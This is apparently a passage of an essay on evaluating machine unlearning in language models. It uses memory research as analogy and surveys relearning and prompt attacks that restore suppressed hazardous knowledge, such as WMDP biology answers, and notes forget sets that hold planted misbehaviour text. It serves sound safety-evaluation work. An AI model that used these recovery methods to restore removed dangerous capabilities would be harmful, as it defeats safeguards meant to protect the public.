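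Some machine-learning researchers already draw on research into memory. *AI Engram* (2026) applies it to removal. In a network that reconstructs images of handwritten digits, deleting the traces of a target selectively damaged the network's reconstruction of that target. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) instead tests how easily a few images can restore a concept to an unlearned model. It calls easy recovery "short-term forgetting" and takes it as a sign that the information remains in something like long-term memory.

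### Fear that returns after extinction

Extinction is the loss of a learned response when the expected outcome stops following a signal. For example, a rat learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock, then hears the tone without the shock until it stops reacting. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of learning, describes each trial in simplified form as

V ← V + η · (λ − V),

where V is the strength of the association, η is the learning rate, and λ is 1 if a shock follows the tone and 0 if it doesn't. Repeating the tone without the shock brings V back towards zero, its value in a rat that has never received a shock. The theory therefore predicts that extinction is unlearning, and *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this prediction is wrong.

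A rat's extinguished fear of a tone can return, which is evidence against the idea that extinction erases the fear. This can happen after a delay, after a shock without the tone, or when the rat goes back to the place where it learned the fear, an effect called renewal. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes a common version in which animals learn to take a drug in one setting and stop in another, where the drug is unavailable. Their drug-seeking can resume when they return to the first setting.

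Bouton concludes in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old learning in place. After extinction, the tone has two meanings, and the context determines which one the animal responds to. Bouton compares this to hearing "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range.

The Rescorla-Wagner approach can survive with some changes. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that inhibition builds up during extinction and then decays. If E is the original association and I is the inhibition, a simple version is

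V = E − I.

A rat with E = 1 and I = 1 shows no fear, and neither does one with E = 0 and I = 0. If half the inhibition decays, V rises to 0.5 in the first rat and stays at zero in the second. Similarly, an unlearning loss that scores only a model's answers can't distinguish a model that suppresses a capability from one that has lost it. The paper ties part of the inhibition to the place where extinction happened, so it predicts that less fear will return over time if the rat is tested elsewhere. According to the paper, no known experiment had tested this prediction.

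Fear extinction is a good model of refusal training, which adds a new response without directly targeting the old knowledge. It also predicts that a capability may return when the language, format or preceding conversation changes, a sensitivity to context that phantom pain doesn't explain. But extinguished fear can return with time alone, whereas a stored model stays the same until someone changes it.

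*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) cites related experiments on people as support for its approach. In one kind of experiment, people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling something when they see a cue, and later find it harder to recall. This is evidence that the memory has become less accessible, so the experiment is a better parallel for suppression than for removal.

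### Savings in relearning

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting in the 1880s by how much faster he could relearn something. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his measure as

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L,

where L is the time the first learning took and L_t is the time needed to relearn the list after a delay t. If relearning takes half as long, the savings are 0.5. A person who can't recall a single syllable may still relearn the list faster than the first time, so the measure can detect memory that a recall test misses.

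In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with one participant, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to his, although memory after a day was probably better than a smooth curve would predict. Because the study had only one participant, it doesn't measure how much people differ.

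For a model, L should be the amount of training that a never-trained reference needs, because the original model learned the material under very different conditions. The savings depend heavily on which reference is used. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much medical text as their RMU model to reach the same loss, so RMU's savings are 0.33 with that reference. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much as the RMU model, so with that reference the savings are 0.92.

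Savings can also be negative. Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering, so its savings relative to the filtered model are about −20. A negative value shows that the model is harder to train than the reference, but not that it contains less knowledge.

The analogy to savings, the reduced effort needed to relearn something, differs from the analogy to phantom pain because it predicts that loss can be partial and that relearning speed will reveal some of what remains. But relearning speed doesn't show where the knowledge is stored or why the model can't use it. It also doesn't distinguish memory of particular facts from general skills that make new learning easier.

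### Keeping or replacing the phantom pain model

The table tests the four models against the same features of a suppressed capability.

| Feature | Phantom pain | Silent engrams | Extinguished fear | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs eliciting | Usually not | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Stored rather than ongoing | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Problem lies in access or expression | No | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
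| Stays hidden until something changes it | No | For at least eight days | No, can return with time | Not specified |
| Tests can help locate the source | Yes | Yes | Not from behaviour alone | No |

There is a strong case for replacing phantom pain with other models. Silent engrams better explain why a capability can survive without showing in ordinary tests, and why a stronger intervention may reveal it. Extinction is a better model where a method teaches a competing response. Savings during relearning provide a way to measure the retained capability.

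Phantom pain is still a useful guide to testing a pathway. The experiments show why a tester should check that a block is complete, and then try it at another site, before deciding where the source is. The field's history is also a warning, because most investigators turned to the cortex before anyone had properly tested the ganglion.

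## What an unlearning evaluation should test

The right tests depend on what the developer claims. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone proposing an unlearning method state whether it aims to remove information or to make it harder to access. Making it harder to access can mean preventing ordinary users from getting the information, or making it take more work to recover for people who can change the weights, and these two claims need different evidence.

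| Claim | Who must fail to get the capability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't reach it | People who can only exchange text with the system | Varied questions and text attacks on the whole system |
| Recovery is costly | People who can fine-tune the model | Recovery at rising budgets, compared with the cost of teaching a model that never had it |
| The information is gone | Anyone with the weights | All of the above, readings of internal representations, and a match with a never-trained reference |

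### When keeping users out is enough

A company that keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning may only need to show that users can't reach the capability, and suppression can be enough for that. Testers should attack the whole system, including its filters, because that is what users have access to. Fine-tuning the model still gives a cautious estimate of what users could recover, since Che and colleagues found that it nearly always recovered at least as much as the best text attack. But if the capability returns only after fine-tuning, that doesn't refute the claim that users can't reach it.

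The system being tested may include more than the model. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories, then deleted the original records from an AI agent's memory. The agent had also stored summaries of the chats, and the summaries still leaked secrets, with a worst-case leakage score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and deleting them too reduced it to zero in these tests. Unlearning applied to the model's weights would not have removed these copies.

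If the company later publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs evidence for a stronger claim.

### What a claim about cost has to include

Anyone who claims that recovery is difficult should state how much data, computing time and skill they assume an attacker has, and should allow for a search for good training settings. Deeb and Roger attacked a published model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to harmful representations to make fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only one setting might have concluded that the protection worked.

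An evaluation should also compare the effort of recovering the capability from the unlearned model with the effort of teaching it to an open model that never had it. If teaching takes no more effort than recovery, the unlearned model gives an attacker no advantage.

Removal is the hardest claim to support, because one genuine recovery refutes it and no number of failed attempts can prove it.

### Checking the target

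Before unlearning, testers should confirm that the original model has the capability and that the forget set covers it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing songs and books word for word. The text of a well-known work rarely appears in only one place. They found exact fragments of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and their examples from the web include a news report, a restaurant review and a computer program.

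One study used a keyword search to build forget sets and applied the same unlearning method to six models. On average, the models could reproduce 21.4% fewer passages from the works they were supposed to forget and 23.4% fewer from those they were supposed to keep. When the researchers instead put the test passages into the forget set, they suppressed the requested text almost completely but also damaged the reproduction of other works and some general abilities. A poor result can therefore come from the choice of forget set as well as the unlearning method.

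### Questions in several formats

The easiest test is to ask the unlearned model for the same knowledge in different ways. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports that rewording the questions, or adding five worked examples to the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Testers should also ask in several languages, because *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

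The scoring method can change the conclusion too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an attack that searches for a string of text to put before each question. With this string, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 53.9% when the software compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% when it checked what the model wrote. Much of the knowledge seems to have returned by the first measure, but little by the second.

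Writing an answer is also harder than choosing a letter, so some of this difference would appear in any model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage separately for each format. Each format should have its own scores for the original model and a never-trained one, or testers may mistake a harder format for better unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve methods and likewise found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success.

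### Tasks that depend on the lost knowledge

A model that no longer states a fact may still use it. To test for this, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, combined single facts into questions with six logical structures. One question, for example, asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model needs to know that he was a French citizen to work out the answer, but the question never mentions France. The researchers calculated

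forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning),

so 100% means that the model gets every question wrong and 0% means that nothing has changed.

One method, which subtracts a change associated with the unwanted knowledge from the weights, scored 63.5% on chains of facts like this one but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Gradient ascent on the same model scored 88.6% on the backward questions but 33.3% on questions answered by eliminating alternatives. The type of question that reveals the most knowledge differs between methods, so testers can't rely on a single type.

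These scores compare each model only with its own earlier performance. Some questions may narrow the possible answers enough for a model never trained on the material to guess well, which would make forgetting look less complete than it is.

Testing for skills requires broader tasks. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. Testers should give the model new mathematical problems and compare its performance with that of a model trained without the material, because a model that can't reproduce the original solutions may still have the skill.

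### Reading the internal representations

Probes and the logit lens can find knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal. They take less compute than most recovery training, so it makes sense to use them first. If they read the forgotten answers better from the unlearned model than from a reference model never trained on them, that is strong evidence that the knowledge wasn't removed. If they find nothing, testing has to continue, because Kaleem's models relearned facts quickly even when probes could barely find them.

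### Recovery training at rising budgets

Some relearning tests, such as the one in *BLADE* (2026), fine-tune the model on the forget set itself. This is a reasonable way to measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore the capability, if the attacker could get the same material. But successful relearning is weak evidence that unlearning failed to remove the capability, because the training supplies the answers.

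To test removal, an evaluation must train the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others that are independent of them, as Deeb and Roger did. But facts that look independent may not be. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictional authors existed, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, even though it had no knowledge of the authors to recover, probably because patterns shared between the questions helped it guess.

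Testers should start with very little training and increase it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on a model treated with RMU, in which fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model so much biology, so this recovery is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than the same recovery after thousands of examples would be.

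At each budget, testers should try several training settings and kinds of text and record the best result. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as those used for unlearning. Pal found that a model can be substantially more or less vulnerable to training on the forgotten subject than to training on other subjects.

The size of the increase can also mislead when methods start from different scores. A model that rises from 25% to 60% has a much larger increase than one that rises from 50% to 60%, but both finish with the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions of models that have almost the same accuracy before recovery training and measures their accuracy afterwards on facts left out of that training.

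### Comparing with a never-trained reference

The target score on the forgotten examples is what a model never trained on them would get, and this may be far above zero. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model retrained without those examples still scored 75.18% on them.

Testers should run every test on both the unlearned model and the reference model. If they fine-tune one or round its weights, they should do the same to the other.

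### A positive control and a sham

A positive control for a recovery test is a model that testers already know has kept the knowledge, such as the one in which Deeb and Roger froze the layers holding invented birthdays before unlearning. If the test can't recover those birthdays, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Testers should make the control as similar as possible to the model under test, since deliberately hidden knowledge may be unusually easy to recover.

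A sham intervention repeats a procedure without the part that is supposed to produce the effect. For unlearning, testers could apply the same method, at the same strength, to unrelated material and then run the same tests. If performance on the original target also falls in this model, some of the apparent forgetting is general damage.

Attacks need a similar check. Feng and colleagues point out that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough in principle to encode the answers behind the 55% accuracy reported for one text attack on WMDP's biology questions. To see whether such a string could raise scores by itself, they made a copy of a small Llama model memorise the test, then used that copy to find a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the increase can't have come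 from reversing it. However, this is a more extreme case than a normal attack, because they found the string using a model that had memorised the answers.

Pain researchers use similar controls because an injection can seem to work for the wrong reason. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* cites false-positive rates of 20% to over 40% for some diagnostic injections when doctors checked them against saline or a second anaesthetic. The table matches the controls used in pain research to those for unlearning.

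| Unlearning evaluation | Nerve block study | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Run the recovery test on a model known to hide the knowledge | Check before the block that tapping the neuroma causes phantom pain | Relying on a test that can't detect what it is looking for |
| Apply the unlearning method to unrelated material | Inject saline | Attributing a side effect of the procedure to the treatment |
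| Ask in several formats and languages | Tap the neuroma again after the block | Mistaking a partial block for a complete one |
| Read and alter different layers | Numb the nerve, then the ganglion, then the nerve roots | Putting the source in the wrong place |
| Hide from graders which model wrote each answer | Give the lidocaine without announcing it | Letting expectations affect the result |

Vaso and colleagues used saline and unannounced lidocaine. They had no equivalent of the never-trained reference, because nobody can examine the same amputee with a nervous system that never produced phantom pain.

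### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Testers give three models the same recovery training on some facts and then test them on others. The original model scores 72%, the unlearned model 64% and a never-trained model 34%.

The raw recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's score by the original's, is

64 / 72 = 89%.

By this measure, the never-trained model has a recovery rate of 34 / 72, or 47%, though it had nothing to recover. Subtracting its score from both of the others corrects for this:

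(64 − 34) / (72 − 34) = 30 / 38 = 79%.

The unlearned model has therefore kept 79% of the original's advantage over a model that never learned the facts. The correction matters more when unlearning works well. If the unlearned model had scored 36%, the raw rate would be 50%, which would suggest a serious failure, but the corrected rate would be only 5%.

A model that had lost none of the information could plausibly score 79%, so that score doesn't show that unlearning removed the other 21%. Deeb and Roger's model with the hidden birthdays scored 98% originally and 83% after recovery training, while a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2%. The corrected rate for the model with the hidden birthdays is therefore (83 − 31.2) / (98 − 31.2), or 78%, even though the layers that had learned the birthdays hadn't changed. The match with the example isn't exact, because the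 98% comes from before any recovery training.

A sham, here a model that has unlearned unrelated material, could help explain the gap. If the sham scored 66% after the same recovery training, general damage would account for 6 of the 8 points between the original and the unlearned model. With 66% as the upper limit, the corrected rate would be (64 − 34) / (66 − 34), or 94%.

An evaluation also needs enough questions to distinguish the methods it compares. Deeb and Roger combined two runs of 157 questions and calculated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points for each score. If each of the three main scores here came from 314 questions and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from about 61% to 97%. This interval is narrow enough to show that much of the knowledge survived, but too wide to rank two methods whose rates differ by ten points.

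### Recommendations from 2026

In their position paper on the term "machine unlearning", Yoon and colleagues ask researchers who claim to have unlearned a dataset to name a reference model, explain how they made it, and report how much the unlearned model's behaviour differs from the reference model's, including on the abilities it should keep. They also call for new tasks that test skills learned from the forget set, and for attempts to recover what the model has supposedly forgotten. For example, if the forget set contains text planted to make a model misbehave, testers should check whether the misbehaviour has stopped.

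Xu and colleagues' survey covers a wider range of requests, including ones to remove a fact or a skill without a list of documents. Its framework has five layers, which record what should go and what should stay, which parts of the system are in scope, where the information is, what the method changes, and what the tests support. The survey sorts the evidence into six dimensions:

- Efficacy is how far the target's influence has fallen.
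- Specificity is whether unrelated knowledge has stayed the same.
- Utility is how well the system performs the tasks it should still be able to do.
- Robustness is how well the removal withstands attempts at recovery.
- Persistence is whether it lasts through later updates and use.
- Completeness is whether the tests cover every relevant part of the system.

Under the survey's decision rule, a system passes only if

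V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ,

where V is the target's remaining influence, Q is performance on what the system should keep, and D is unwanted change elsewhere. Researchers set the limits ε, η and κ before judging the results. The conditions have to hold for every listed route by which the information could return, every kind of access and every time of testing. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. Even a pass covers only the conditions that the researchers tested.

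The two sets of recommendations complement each other. The survey's framework is easier to apply because requests to remove hazardous skills rarely come with a precise forget set. But its limits are only as sound as the reasons for choosing them, and a never-trained reference gives V a meaningful target.

### How far current benchmarks go

TOFU comes closest to these recommendations because it includes a model retrained without the data on the forgotten authors. Its main score compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour correct answers over incorrect ones. However, Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the answers as success. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so they may be easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training.

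MUSE also uses a retrained model as a reference when measuring privacy leakage, but when measuring memorisation it scores less overlap with the original text as better. A retrained model might still have some overlap with the text, and a model that refused every question would have almost none. MUSE tests whether a model stays useful through a series of unlearning requests, but according to Xu and colleagues it doesn't check whether material removed earlier stays removed.

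WMDP has no never-trained reference, so a low score can support a claim about suppression but not one about removal.

Qian and colleagues list TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as having no recovery attacks. This is true of the standard benchmarks, though researchers have added attacks in their own studies. Xu and colleagues note that the original WMDP study fine-tuned a model on the cybersecurity forget set after RMU. They also describe OpenUnlearning, a newer framework that tests models after relearning and after rounding their weights. In OpenUnlearning's comparison, gradient difference suppressed memorised material well but scored badly on privacy because its behaviour differed from the reference model's. Leaving out the privacy score reversed a ranking in gradient difference's favour, which is a good reason to publish the separate scores as well as any average.

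Developers' own evaluations are harder to assess, partly because of the secrecy that Li and colleagues described. An important strength of Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro is that they compare the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking material, which helps isolate the effect of the cuts. But the scores don't show how much fine-tuning would close the gap, so they are evidence of a modest reduction in ability but not of how long it would last.

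### Difficulties that remain

Even a thorough recovery test can miss surviving information, for example if an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the model. A positive control with facts hidden this way would show whether a test can find them, but testers can't build a control for every way of hiding information.

Skills are harder to test because they don't divide into independent facts. The best available test is to give the same practice to the unlearned model and to a model never trained on the skill, then compare how much each improves.

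The reference is therefore most important where it is hardest to get. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes retraining a modern language model without the forget set as computationally infeasible. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if researchers explain what the substitutes represent. A researcher might train smaller models on filtered data, use a version saved before the material entered training, or repeat only the stage of training that introduced it. None of these fully replaces a retrained model of the same size, because larger models may store knowledge differently and learn faster.

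Proving removal may also be unnecessary. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access. This is a good argument when recovery really is difficult. If restoring a capability takes as much data, computing and skill as teaching it to another available model, traces left in the weights give an attacker little practical help.

It is hard to know whether recovering a capability takes enough effort to stop attackers. Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, but still needed only the text of perhaps a few hundred papers. A published model also stays available while attackers find easier methods. Developers who rely on recovery being difficult should therefore report the easiest successful recovery and what the testers tried, and repeat the tests as attacks improve.
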